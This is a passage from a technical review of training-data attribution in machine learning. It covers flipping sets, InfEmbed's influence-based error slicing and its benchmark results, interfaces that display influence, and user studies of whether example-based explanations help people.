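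Failing to find a set proves much less than finding one. Suppose the prediction in the running example flips when it falls below 0, which requires a fall of more than 1. The estimated falls from removing A, B and C total only 0.64, and removing D or E would raise the prediction. The basic method therefore reports that no flipping set exists, although removing A and B would flip the prediction.

The same caution applies to the essays, where the search found no set for 88% of test cases. A flipping set almost certainly exists for every essay the model didn't grade as an A. Removing all the training essays with lower grades would leave only A essays, and a model trained on those would predict an A for nearly any essay. The search can't even show that the smallest flipping set is large, because its estimates may be too low.

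Ruling out a small flipping set requires an exact search or a proven lower bound on the size of any flipping set. In the running example, an exact search shows that the largest drop from removing one point is 0.3, so no single removal can flip the prediction.

Even a large confirmed effect may be unremarkable, since every dataset has a most influential set. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) examines when a regression is fragile purely because of randomness in the data. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) develops formal tests of whether a set's influence is excessive.

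### Several sets can explain the same prediction

If the threshold in the running example were 0.5 instead of 0, no single removal would flip the prediction, but removing any two of A, B and C would. The three possible pairs would explain the prediction equally well, so naming only A and B would wrongly suggest that C didn't matter.

Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this would complicate challenges to a decision. A student might show that one set of essays was irrelevant, and the school could then point to another set that also supports the grade. The set can also depend on the random seed, if training uses one.

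Konrad and Kuschnig point out that when two sets have almost equal effects, small errors can change which one ranks first but hardly change the size of the largest effect. An analyst can therefore be more confident about how much a prediction could change than about which points are responsible. It helps to repeat the search without some members of the first set, and to report any other sets with similar effects.

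## Grouping test predictions that share a training cause

An engineer with hundreds of errors needs to know which ones share a source, because one change to the data might correct them all. Tracing a single error, as Koh and Liang did for one misclassified child, doesn't show which other errors have the same source. Grouping test points instead of training points is a way to find them.

### Wrong for the same reason

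Slice discovery methods automatically search for slices (groups of test points) on which a model is inaccurate, without using metadata such as age or hospital. They use held-out data because a large network makes so few errors on its training data that those errors reveal little.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, also require that the errors in a slice be "wrong for the same reason". Their example is a network that detects hip fractures and is then used at a new hospital. It may make some errors there because it relied on a trace of the first hospital's scanner, and others because the two hospitals see different patients. The two problems need different remedies, so a slice that mixed them would be hard to act on.

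In InfEmbed, two predictions have the same reason if each training example affects both by about the same amount. The method uses clustering to group such predictions.

### How InfEmbed forms slices

Grouping test points starts by listing every training example's influence on each test point's loss. Wang and colleagues call the list for one test point its influence explanation. With a million training examples, each list has a million entries, which is too many for practical clustering.

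InfEmbed therefore replaces each list with an influence embedding, a short vector. It approximates the inverse Hessian by M Λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, where the columns of M are the directions in which the loss curves most and Λ holds the curvature along each. The embedding of an example z is

μ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Mᵀ ∇L(z).

Each entry in an example's embedding is the slope of the example's loss along one direction, divided by the square root of the curvature along that direction. The dot product of a training embedding and a test embedding gives the training example's influence on the test example. Each embedding usually has 100 entries, one for each direction kept.

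The five-point regression has only one parameter, so the embedding is a single number. Take two test points, F at (1, 2) and G at (2, 2.5), with half the squared error as the loss. The model predicts 1 and 2, both too low, and both losses have a gradient of −1. Dividing each gradient by the square root of the average curvature, which is 11/5, gives both points an embedding of −0.67, so InfEmbed would put them in the same slice. They also have the same influence explanation. Removing A or B would raise either loss by an estimated 0.18, removing C would raise it by 0.27, and removing D or E would lower it by 0.32.

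Wang and colleagues prove that the squared distance between two test points' influence explanations is at most a constant times the squared distance between their embeddings. Test points with nearly identical embeddings therefore have nearly identical explanations. Points with distant embeddings may also have similar explanations, so the method may split errors that share a cause.

The last step is K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It starts with K centres, then repeatedly assigns each test point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its points. The analyst has to choose K, which is difficult without knowing how many kinds of error there are.

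A second version, InfEmbed-Rule, instead takes a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, such as 40% and 25 test points. It keeps a group that meets both conditions and drops one that is too small. It splits any other group into three with K-means and checks each part the same way. Because it doesn't split the groups it keeps, a large group can still contain errors with different causes.

To suggest a cause, InfEmbed adds up the embeddings in a slice and takes the dot product of the sum with each training embedding. The training examples with the most negative dot products are the slice's opponents, whose influence raises its loss the most. For F and G, the opponents are D and E.

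### Similar representations and similar errors

If InfEmbed uses only the gradients of a network's last layer, the similarity of two test points has a simple form. Write r for the representation that enters this layer, p for the list of predicted probabilities, and y for the correct label as a list of zeros with a single 1. The dot product of the two gradients is

(r · r′) × ((y − p) · (y′ − p′)).

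The first factor is high if the network represents the two inputs similarly, and the second if it makes similar errors on them.

Suppose a network gives a healthy patient a 90% chance of pneumonia. The error y − p is (0.9, −0.9), with the healthy class listed first. A second patient has a similar scan. The network represents the two scans as (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose dot product is 4. The table shows three possibilities for the second patient.

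| Second patient | Predicted chance of pneumonia | Error | Product of the errors | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 80% | (0.8, −0.8) | 1.44 | 5.76 |
| Healthy | 10% | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Has pneumonia | 20% | (−0.8, 0.8) | −1.44 | −5.76 |

Clustering by representation alone would treat all three cases alike. The gradients group the two false alarms together, give the correct prediction little weight, and point the missed case in the opposite direction. (InfEmbed also weights the gradients by curvature, and K-means uses distances, which depend on the vectors' lengths as well as on their dot product.)

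Because the embedding includes the error, InfEmbed tends to separate wrong predictions from correct ones on similar inputs. A slice's accuracy can therefore be much lower than the model's accuracy on all inputs that fit the slice's description. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the example of a model with 90% accuracy on images of zebras with people. A method that returned only the misclassified 10% would suggest that the model always fails on such images.

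### Tests with planted faults

dcbench is a collection of 1,235 trained models with known faults. Its designers made one kind of example rare in the training data, created a misleading correlation, or gave some examples wrong labels. The strongest earlier method on this benchmark came from *Domino* (2022). Domino represents images with CLIP, a separate model trained on pictures and captions, and fits clusters that also take labels and predictions into account.

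The table gives the share of a discovered slice's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the planted slice, first for InfEmbed and then for Domino.

| Data | Rare examples | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.65, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.67, 0.60 |
| Medical images | 0.57, 0.39 | 0.62, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.58 |
| Brain-wave recordings | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.81, 0.90 |

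InfEmbed did better in eight of the nine settings. Wang and colleagues also report that its slices were more coherent in all eight, but this is weak evidence because they measured coherence by the quantity that InfEmbed minimises and Domino does not.

A later method, MCSD, also beat Domino. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* and tested it on 886 of the natural-image models. It scored 0.61 for rare examples, 0.47 for correlations and 0.61 for wrong labels. They didn't test InfEmbed, and their scores aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues', since Domino scored 0.53 for rare examples in their tests and 0.40 in Wang and colleagues'. InfEmbed's lead over Domino was larger than MCSD's on rare examples and close to it on the other faults.

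The other benchmark, SpotCheck, consists of artificial pictures of shapes in which a network has to detect squares. Plumb and colleagues mislabelled training images with certain combinations of features, such as a square together with a circle, so that the network would fail on exactly those combinations. They can then count false discoveries, which requires knowing every weakness of the model.

InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot. But 15% of the slices InfEmbed returned matched no planted weakness, compared with 3% to 9% for the other four methods, so an engineer using it would investigate more false leads.

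Even the higher discovery rate is uncertain, because its reported margin of 0.09 is larger than the gap to PlaneSpot. Wang and colleagues also used a simpler version of the benchmark, with four varying features instead of six to eight. Their scores for the three other rivals match those Plumb and colleagues published for the harder version, so the comparison appears to mix the two versions. Finding weaknesses is much harder with real photographs. When Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses in models trained on photographs, the best method found only 48% of them, even with looser criteria for success. They tested PlaneSpot and three earlier methods, but not InfEmbed, which didn't exist yet.

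### Slices of ordinary errors

Wang and colleagues then applied InfEmbed-Rule to a network that classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories with about 69% accuracy. It returned 25 slices containing a total of 954 images, on which the network's accuracy was 34.9%. In one slice, the network mostly mistook sidewinders for horned vipers, and the opponents were hard-to-classify horned vipers.

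Another slice combined vine snakes with analog clocks. Its opponents came from various classes, but all contained a clock hand, which is shaped like a thin snake. A person sorting errors by subject would be unlikely to group these two classes. In a third slice, the network misclassified wedding gowns as "groom". The opponents were labelled "groom" but showed both a groom and a gown.

To simplify the search, the researchers looked for these opponents in the test set instead of the training set, arguing that the two sets have the same distribution. The result can suggest what kind of image confuses the network, but it can't identify the training images that did so. It may also exaggerate the role of hard images, because a network usually has larger errors, and so larger gradients, on images it wasn't trained on.

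The second dataset was AGNews, whose 7,600 test articles fall into four categories. InfEmbed with K = 25 produced nine slices with at most 10% accuracy, which together contained 438 of the model's 475 errors. The model classified all 45 business articles in one slice as world news, perhaps because the articles mentioned countries. It classified another slice of 139 articles, mostly about technology companies, as business, but their label was science and technology. The researchers suspect that some of these labels are wrong.

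Influence may have added little here, because sorting the errors by true and predicted label would have found nearly the same two groups. By the paper's counts, the model classified about 49 business articles as world news, and the first slice contains 45 of them. It classified about 142 science articles as business, and the second slice contains at least 120 of them. With four categories, the error term in the similarity formula can largely determine the slices, whereas the slice of snakes and clocks includes examples from different categories.

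### Do the opponents cause the errors?

The only test of training opponents with a known cause used X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to classify into five age groups. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from the mid-puberty class and left the test images unchanged. The network could learn to recognise the class by the added signal and would then fail on mid-puberty test images, which lacked it.

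InfEmbed-Rule returned two slices for each of the three signals, and the least accurate slice consisted mainly of mid-puberty images. About 80% of that slice's top 50 opponents were training images with the planted signal.

Since every mid-puberty training image carried the signal, we can't tell from the 80% figure whether the signal or the class was responsible. The result is still worth taking seriously, because training images from the same class normally help a prediction. Finding them among the most harmful ones is surprising, and a learned shortcut would explain it. Repeating the analysis on a network trained without the signal would settle the matter. If the shortcut is the cause, there should be far fewer mid-puberty opponents.

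Wang and colleagues also never retrained the model without a slice's opponents. Such a test would need control groups matched to the opponents for class and source. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses similar controls for influential sentences: random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, and sentences chosen for their vocabulary.

Retraining matters because errors in influence estimates carry over to InfEmbed's clusters. In the five-point regression, F and G have identical embeddings, and D and E are opponents of both. The influence estimates predict that removing D and E would lower the loss on F and G by 0.64 each, which is more than either point's entire loss. Retraining without D and E raises the slope to 1.78. The loss on F falls from 0.50 to 0.02, but the loss on G rises from 0.13 to 0.56 because the line now passes far above it.

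The compression also introduces error, because InfEmbed keeps the directions with the most curvature, while the inverse Hessian gives the most weight to those with the least. In the ASTRA experiments, good influence estimates depended on these flatter directions. For large networks, the InfEmbed experiments also used only some layers, such as the top two linear layers of the AGNews model.

Adding up the embeddings in a slice can also hide opponents. A training example that harms half of the slice and helps the other half scores close to zero, just as opposite effects cancelled in Choi and colleagues' training groups. The opponents of several individual members are therefore worth checking. *DeMix* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses vectors of influences to distinguish wrong labels, faulty features and misleading correlations, which a single total could not do.

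### Clustering by representation alone

Methods that ignore training influence take less computation and don't need the training data, but their results depend heavily on whether they use the model's errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) ran K-means on representations alone for four image datasets with known groups on which the model does poorly. In the clusters that best matched those groups, only 5% to 21% of the top ten members belonged to them. The researchers attribute this to clustering without information about the model's errors.

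Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100%. It requires a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those alone. CB-SLICE clusters the model's errors by the concepts behind them. In some slices, the model predicted every concept correctly, but the combination was rare in training. For example, men with blonde hair and no big nose made up about 1.5% of the male images, while women with the same features made up about 22% of the female images. This rarity suggests a cause in the training data without any influence estimates, but someone has to supply suitable concepts. Konforti and colleagues didn't test InfEmbed either, so nobody has shown whether InfEmbed does better or worse than the newer methods.

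Representations can also lack the information needed to find a fault. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, so clusters of their representations may miss problems in how an image was taken. InfEmbed has the same weakness if it uses only the last layer. Gradients from earlier layers may preserve more of this information.

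Still, representation-based methods have found real shortcuts. The method in *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) recovered a known one, in which a network used chest drains, a treatment for collapsed lungs, as a sign of the condition. It also suggested a new shortcut involving ECG cables.

Yu and colleagues define coherence differently, which is why the choice of method depends on the purpose. Their method links each test point to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's representation and looks for a group with high loss and many links between its members. On chest X-rays of healthy patients, it found a slice of side views on which the model's accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 91.0% overall. Such a slice is easy to recognise because its members look alike. The snakes and clocks would probably score poorly on this measure, although they may share a training cause.

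Other methods also use similarity to search the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces a language model's failures by finding training answers with similar behaviour and counting how many came from each cluster of questions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training texts that the model represents similarly, but explicitly makes no claim about their influence.

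*Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) clusters the gradients of training examples to find different ways of solving a task. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) reports that these clusters matched known functional groups with an F1 score of 98.7%. This supports InfEmbed's premise that examples can be grouped by their gradients, but not its use of curvature or its account of errors.

### Finding the missing errors and naming the feature

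Wang and colleagues acknowledge that InfEmbed can find only errors that occur in the test set. If the mid-puberty test images had carried the same tag as the training images, the network would probably have classified them correctly, and InfEmbed would have found no slice. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network performed much better on scans from its training hospitals than on scans from Indiana. An engineer who wants to find a shortcut has to include test data on which the shortcut fails.

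A person also has to identify what the opponents have in common, which can be difficult even with expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues divided 107 test X-rays from a COVID-19 classifier into three clusters. A layperson would struggle to see how the clusters differed, so they looked at the patients' other diagnoses. In one cluster, three of the six false positives had SARS and two had pneumocystis, another lung infection. This suggests the network confused COVID-19 with other lung diseases, though six cases are too few to rule out chance.

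Later researchers have tried to automate the naming. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses medical reports and patient records to describe what the errors share. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which groups AI agents' failures, applies a stricter rule. A language model describes each group, and the method accepts the description only if it fits every failure in the group and no similar failure outside it. Under this rule, "contains something shaped like a clock hand" would have to fit every error in the snakes-and-clocks slice and none of the nearby errors that InfEmbed left out.

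## Showing groups to people and testing whether they help

InfEmbed put snakes and clocks into one slice, but a person had to notice that the slice's opponents all contained a clock hand. What people notice depends partly on what the screen shows them. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should start from users' needs instead of concentrating on mathematical soundness.

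### What to show for one group

The panel below describes a group of errors by a pneumonia network. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Size | 46 test scans, or 2.3% of the test set |
| Labels and predictions | 41 healthy patients, 39 of whom the network calls ill; 5 patients with pneumonia, all of whom it calls ill |
| Typical members | The six scans nearest the group's centre, and six random ones |
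| Helpful training points | Scans of healthy patients taken with portable machines |
| Opponents | 300 positive scans, all from one hospital |
| Estimated effect of removing the opponents | Average loss on the group falls by 0.12 |
| Measured effect | Falls by 0.07 ± 0.02, over ten training runs with the opponents and ten without |
| Control | Removing 300 positive scans from all the hospitals: falls by 0.01 ± 0.02 |

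The user can judge from the size how many errors a correction could fix and whether an apparent pattern could be chance. The labels and predictions show when a group is just one kind of confusion, as with the business articles that a model misclassified as world news. Scans near the centre make a group look more uniform than it is, so the panel also includes random members. The last three rows show how far off the estimate is and whether these 300 scans matter more than any other 300 positive scans.

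Users may still not know what the training images they see have in common. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines attribution to training examples with attribution to features, and displays the result as saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. For the snakes and clocks, such a map might highlight the clock hands.

### Interfaces that group by feature explanations

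Several interfaces already display predictions grouped by feature explanations. They can show that a network relies on a metal token in many X-rays, but not which training scans caused it to do so.

Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, worked for a year with medical and machine-learning experts at NYU Langone Medical Center. One model predicted from a patient's medications whether the hospital would admit the patient. For each prediction, their software looks for the fewest features whose removal would change it, much as other researchers look for the fewest training points. The user then works in three steps:

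1. See how the model's scores are spread over correct and incorrect predictions of each kind.
2. Look at groups of patients whose explanations contain the same features, and at the accuracy for each group. One group might depend on ondansetron, a drug against nausea, and sodium chloride.
3. Open a group and compare the full records of patients who share an explanation but have different outcomes.

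The third step is the most likely to reveal a cause. If two patients share an explanation but the model's prediction is correct for only one, the rest of their records may show what the model missed.

Exact matching puts explanations that differ by a single feature into separate groups. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) instead clusters explanations by similarity and draws each one as a dot on a two-dimensional map. Nearby dots should have similar explanations, and isolated dots may be cases that the model treats unusually. The researchers designed the system with data scientists for debugging, choosing features and detecting bias.

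Chan, Nonato and colleagues (2020), in *MELODY*, object that such maps become cluttered and don't show which features the members of a cluster share. They use a matrix instead, with groups of cases as rows and groups of features as columns. Their algorithm forms both kinds of group together and tries to lose as little information as possible. In one of their small examples, four cases (rows) have these weights on four features:

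| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Case 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The summary has two groups of cases and two groups of features. Cases 1 and 2 put a total weight of 0.4 on features 1 and 2, and cases 3 and 4 put a total of 0.6 on features 3 and 4. The summary loses no information about cases 1 and 2. But a reader who reconstructs case 4's weights from the summary and the row and column totals would get 0.067 for feature 3, which case 4 doesn't use. The algorithm measures this kind of loss to set the number of groups.

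The same matrix could display training influence, with groups of test points as rows and groups of training points as columns. But influence can be negative, and MELODY's calculation requires numbers that aren't. Taking absolute values would make harmful data look helpful. Using separate matrices for helpful and harmful influence would avoid this.

### What maps and totals hide

An influence embedding usually has about 100 entries, and a map keeps two dimensions. Suppose two errors have the embeddings (3, 0, 1) and (3, 0, −1), and the map shows only the first two entries, so both errors appear at the same point. A training example with the embedding (0, 0, 2) has an influence of +2 on one error and −2 on the other, so it would help one and harm the other.

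More elaborate projections can't avoid this distortion entirely. Four points that are all equally far apart can't be drawn that way on a flat page, so some pairs have to look closer than others. It is safer to form the groups from the full embeddings, use the map only for browsing, and check which training points two neighbours on the map share before treating them as one problem.

Totals, like maps, can hide how a group affects predictions. In the five-point regression, removing D and E was estimated to lower the loss on F, the test point at (1, 2), by 0.64. For a test point at (1, 0), the estimate is a rise of 0.64. The average of the two is zero, so a panel showing only the average would suggest that D and E don't matter.

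A profile avoids this by showing a separate bar for each class or slice. Choi and colleagues compared clusters across the ten digits in this way and found opposite effects within a single group. But the bars are still estimates. Retraining without D and E changes the two losses by −0.48 and +1.08, so the average loss actually rises by 0.30.

*FastIF* (2020) draws the individual influences behind such profiles. It shows 400 sentence pairs that a model misclassified, 100 from MultiNLI's evaluation data and 300 from HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as shared words. The errors form circles around the training examples. Links between errors and training examples show the influence by their strength and colour, and each training example sits near the errors it is linked to.

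The method also averages each training example's influence on the errors in each set, then correlates these averages between sets. A strong positive correlation would mean that the same training data tend to help or harm both sets. This is close to what an engineer comparing the sets wants to know, and the correlation doesn't depend on how the map looks.

### Displaying influence for a language model

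*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how training texts influence the answers of a fine-tuned language model. The user highlights words in the model's answer, and the software lists the training texts with the highest and lowest influence on those words. It shows two of each by default and can show up to ten, with ten keywords for each list and a histogram of the influence scores for the whole training set. A second view compares the model's answer with a different wording that the user supplies.

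The paper illustrates this with a fictional developer whose model sometimes attributes the 2023 Hawaii wildfires to directed-energy weapons. She compares the training texts listed as influential for that answer with those listed for "dry weather". The most influential text for the weapons answer is a social media post that spreads the conspiracy theory, while most of the texts for dry weather have little to do with the fires. After she deletes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again, it stops repeating the theory.

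The comparison is a good way to find a possible cause, but the repair doesn't confirm that the post was to blame. The developer removed the post and added new articles at the same time, and the new articles might have been enough on their own. Fine-tuning without the post or the new articles would separate the effects of the two changes.

In the paper's other scenario, a college technologist checks a model's definition of an initial public offering, finds the same definition in a training text, and concludes that the answer is credible. That inference is unsafe because the developer's model also had a training text behind its answer about directed-energy weapons. Attribution can show a user where a statement may have come from, but the user still has to judge the source.

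Some displays use the word "influence" to mean similarity. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface whose Influence Tracing feature retrieves the training documents closest to the user's prompt. This can help people explore possible sources, but it doesn't measure how the documents affected the model. Users can't tell from a list of documents which of the two it reflects, so the screen should state how it ranked them.

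### Outliers and copies at the top of the list

A list of the most influential examples often contains outliers and mislabelled examples, and the same ones reappear for many different predictions. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, explain why. An unusual example tends to have a high loss and a large gradient, so it moves the parameters a long way and affects predictions all over the dataset. They therefore divide an example's influence by the size of that movement:

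relative influence of z = (influence of z on the test point) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Suppose an outlier moves a model's two parameters by (6, 8) and an ordinary example moves them by (3, 0), and only the first parameter matters for the prediction. Their influences are 6 and 3, so the outlier ranks first. The lengths of the movements are 10 and 3, so the relative influences are 0.6 and 1, and the ordinary example ranks first. In effect, the score measures how precisely an example's effect is aimed at this prediction.

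A second version divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss. This corresponds to limiting the expected change in the model's losses instead of the change in its parameters.

Barshan and colleagues listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Ordinary influence selected only 4,869 different images for the 50,000 places, while relative influence selected 26,430 on average. The network gave an average probability of 0.511 to the images chosen by ordinary influence and 0.928 to those chosen by relative influence, so the relative influence lists contained far fewer images that were difficult for the network.

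The researchers also retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence moved the parameters by 0.039 on average, about ten times as much as removing those chosen by relative influence.

Relative influence is useful for choosing which examples to show, but it can't estimate the effect of removing them. The five-point regression has only one parameter, so every training point gets a relative influence of exactly +1 or −1. A panel that uses relative influence should still take the group's estimated effect from the methods in earlier sections. An engineer debugging a model may also prefer the original list, because they often need to find outliers and wrong labels.

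Near-duplicates are a separate problem because two copies of a typical image that affects a prediction have the same relative influence and appear next to each other. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues) selects influential points that are diverse and represent the training data well, and *AIDE* (2024) builds explanations from influential examples that are diverse and include contrasting cases. For a group, it may be simpler to show one copy with a count. The count is useful because removing every copy can matter far more than removing one.

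### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can rate an explanation highly without learning anything from it. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) measured both how people rated explanations and what they learned from them. They recruited 114 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 86 who passed attention checks. Participants imagined they were buying a house and saw a model's estimate of whether each house had a high or low value.

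Each participant saw ten houses with no explanation, ten with a chart of feature importance, ten with examples, and ten with both. The examples were training houses similar to the one shown, five with the same predicted value and five with the opposite value. LEAFAGE selects them using a distance that gives more weight to the features that most affect the model's predictions near that house, so it measures similarity based on the model, not how much each example influenced the prediction.

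Participants rated each explanation, decided whether to accept the estimate, and then predicted the model's estimate for another, similar house. *Example and Feature importance-based Explanations for Black-box Machine Learning Models* (Adhikari, 2018) gives the raw counts for the last three columns.

| Explanation | Enough information (1–5) | Confidence (1–5) | Accepted the estimate | Predicted the model correctly | "I do not know" |
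|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 3.52 | 87.0% | 84.0% | 5.7% |
| Feature importance | 3.76 | 3.68 | 85.6% | 72.1% | 7.8% |
| Examples | 4.02 | 3.98 | 89.7% | 88.3% | 1.5% |
| Both | 4.10 | 3.98 | 87.3% | 85.6% | 2.7% |

People preferred feature importance to no explanation, but they were worse at predicting the model's output when shown it. Some said they couldn't tell how a feature's importance related to the prediction, or what value of the feature would change the prediction.

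People rated examples higher than feature importance, but they predicted the model only slightly better with examples than with no explanation, and the difference was not statistically significant. Out of 860 answers in each condition, 88 were wrong with examples and 89 without any explanation. Almost all of the difference came from "I do not know" answers, which fell from 49 without an explanation to 13 with examples. Examples apparently made people more willing to answer without changing how often they were wrong.

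The design limits what we can conclude from the comparison. Every participant saw the same houses with the same explanations, so each type of explanation apparently had its own ten houses. If the ten shown with feature importance happened to be harder, that would explain some of the drop to 72.1%. The task was also easy, since people who know that large new houses cost more can often guess the model's answer without help.

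*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a much larger experiment on feature explanations, with 1,150 participants and three datasets. Participants studied a classifier's decisions over three sessions of five examples, with a short test after each session. Where prior knowledge could help, the researchers chose a set of examples in which the classifier was wrong half the time, so participants couldn't do well just by giving the correct label.

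The experiment also included uninformative explanations, to check whether any picture beside the image would help by making people pay more attention. These explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's output. This result and the house experiment are good reasons to test group displays before using them, because a bad explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation.

### Trust with and without a good model

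In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019) tested explanations based on training influence. Their 22 participants, mainly researchers and students, decided whether a water company should replace a pipe that a network predicted would fail. They knew whether the network's accuracy was 90% or 55%. Before deciding, they saw the ten training pipes with the highest influence on the prediction, the ten with the lowest, both sets, or neither. Each pipe appeared as a line across several axes, such as age, length and diameter.

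With the 90% model, participants rated their trust higher when they saw the top ten, or both sets, than when they saw no training pipes. They also trusted the prediction more with the top ten than with the bottom ten, so the increase wasn't just a response to seeing more data. With the 55% model, trust ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

The display didn't noticeably raise trust in the poor model, which is encouraging. But participants had been told how poor the model was, and 22 people are too few to rule out a moderate increase. A harder and more realistic test would be to withhold the model's accuracy and see whether the training pipes alone made people suspicious.

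Zhou and colleagues also recorded skin conductance and pulse, which they propose as indicators of trust. Some features of these signals varied with the display when the model was accurate. The paper analyzes trust rather than the quality of decisions, and neither the signals nor the ratings show whether people made better decisions about the pipes.

The bottom ten are also hard to interpret. The paper treats them as the pipes least similar to the one in question. If the ranking used signed influence, as the formula suggests, the pipes at the bottom would have the strongest opposite effect, and irrelevant pipes would be in the middle.

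### Testing groups of errors

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether groups help people understand a model. They showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs, called slices, that had been given to a network that detects everyday objects. Each slice contained 20 images of one kind of object, such as giraffes or broccoli. Red borders marked the images in which the network had missed the object. The slices came from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random selection of errors, and participants didn't know which.

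For each slice, participants described a kind of image on which the network does badly and marked which of the 20 images fitted the description. The researchers then collected images that matched each description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if that accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the network's accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching images to check.

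| Source of the slice | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino had a statistically significant advantage over random errors in the number of correct descriptions, but both algorithms had one in the number of fitting images. The researchers used CLIP to find candidate images for the check, which may have slightly favoured Domino because it also uses CLIP to form its slices.

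Participants found PlaneSpot and Domino slices equally coherent, but the proportion of correct descriptions differed between the two methods. Coherence also didn't predict which descriptions of these slices were correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. Finding a clear theme in a group therefore gives people little reason to be more confident that the theme describes a real weakness.

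Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms leave out similar images that the network handles well, as in Plumb and colleagues' zebra example. InfEmbed has the same tendency, so a group panel should also show similar test points from outside the group, with the model's accuracy on them. Several participants asked for more such images.

People also interpret the same slice differently. Three participants described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the PlaneSpot and Domino slices and all different for 30%. It would make sense to ask several people to describe a group independently and to test each description.

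The evaluation of SUBPLEX reports that explanations by subpopulation encouraged users to come up with more ingenious ideas, which may or may not be correct. *FaCT* (2025) describes a survey in which 38 people judged sets of ten images, each set chosen because it strongly activated one concept inside a network. These judgments show whether a set makes sense to people, but Johnson and colleagues found that a set can make sense and still mislead.

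None of these experiments tested groups of errors that share a training cause, or training groups with a measured joint effect. Zhou and colleagues came closest, but they scored their ten pipes separately and used them to explain one prediction at a time. The case for showing such groups to people therefore rests on computational evidence and on examples that researchers found convincing. For now, a group panel is best used to generate hypotheses for someone to check.

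A direct test could extend Johnson and colleagues' design. Participants would see random errors, Domino slices, InfEmbed slices, or InfEmbed slices with their opponents. They would describe the model's weakness and choose which training data to remove or relabel. The researchers could check the descriptions on new images, check the choices by retraining the model, and record trust and satisfaction separately. Another set of participants should see random training examples presented as opponents. If they were as confident in their choices as participants who saw the real opponents, the display would be raising confidence regardless of what it contained.

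## Judging the whole model from groups of examples

A panel about one group of errors can help an engineer fix them, but someone deciding whether a hospital should use a model needs to know about the model as a whole. Researchers often support a set of explanations by reporting its global fidelity, or how well it matches the model's behaviour over all the inputs of interest. They use the term for at least three different properties.

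### Three meanings of global fidelity

- **Agreement.** A simple stand-in built from examples gives the same outputs as the model.
- **Coverage.** The groups on display include most of what the model does, including its errors.
- **Training effects.** The estimated effects of removing training groups are right for many outputs, including ones the analyst didn't start from.

The five-point regression shows that an explanation can match a model's predictions without correctly showing how training examples affect the model. The model is a line with a slope of 1, so it predicts 2 for A and B and 1 for C, D and E. We can build a stand-in for it by choosing A and C as prototypes (real examples that represent similar ones), labeling them with the model's predictions, and giving every other input the label of its nearest prototype. This stand-in matches the model on all five training points. It would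 match equally well with D in place of C, because the model predicts 1 for both. But removing C from the training data lowers the slope by 0.30, while removing D raises it by 0.35, and comparing outputs can't reveal that difference.

Coverage doesn't guarantee agreement either. For example, a single group containing every test input covers all the model's errors but doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do.

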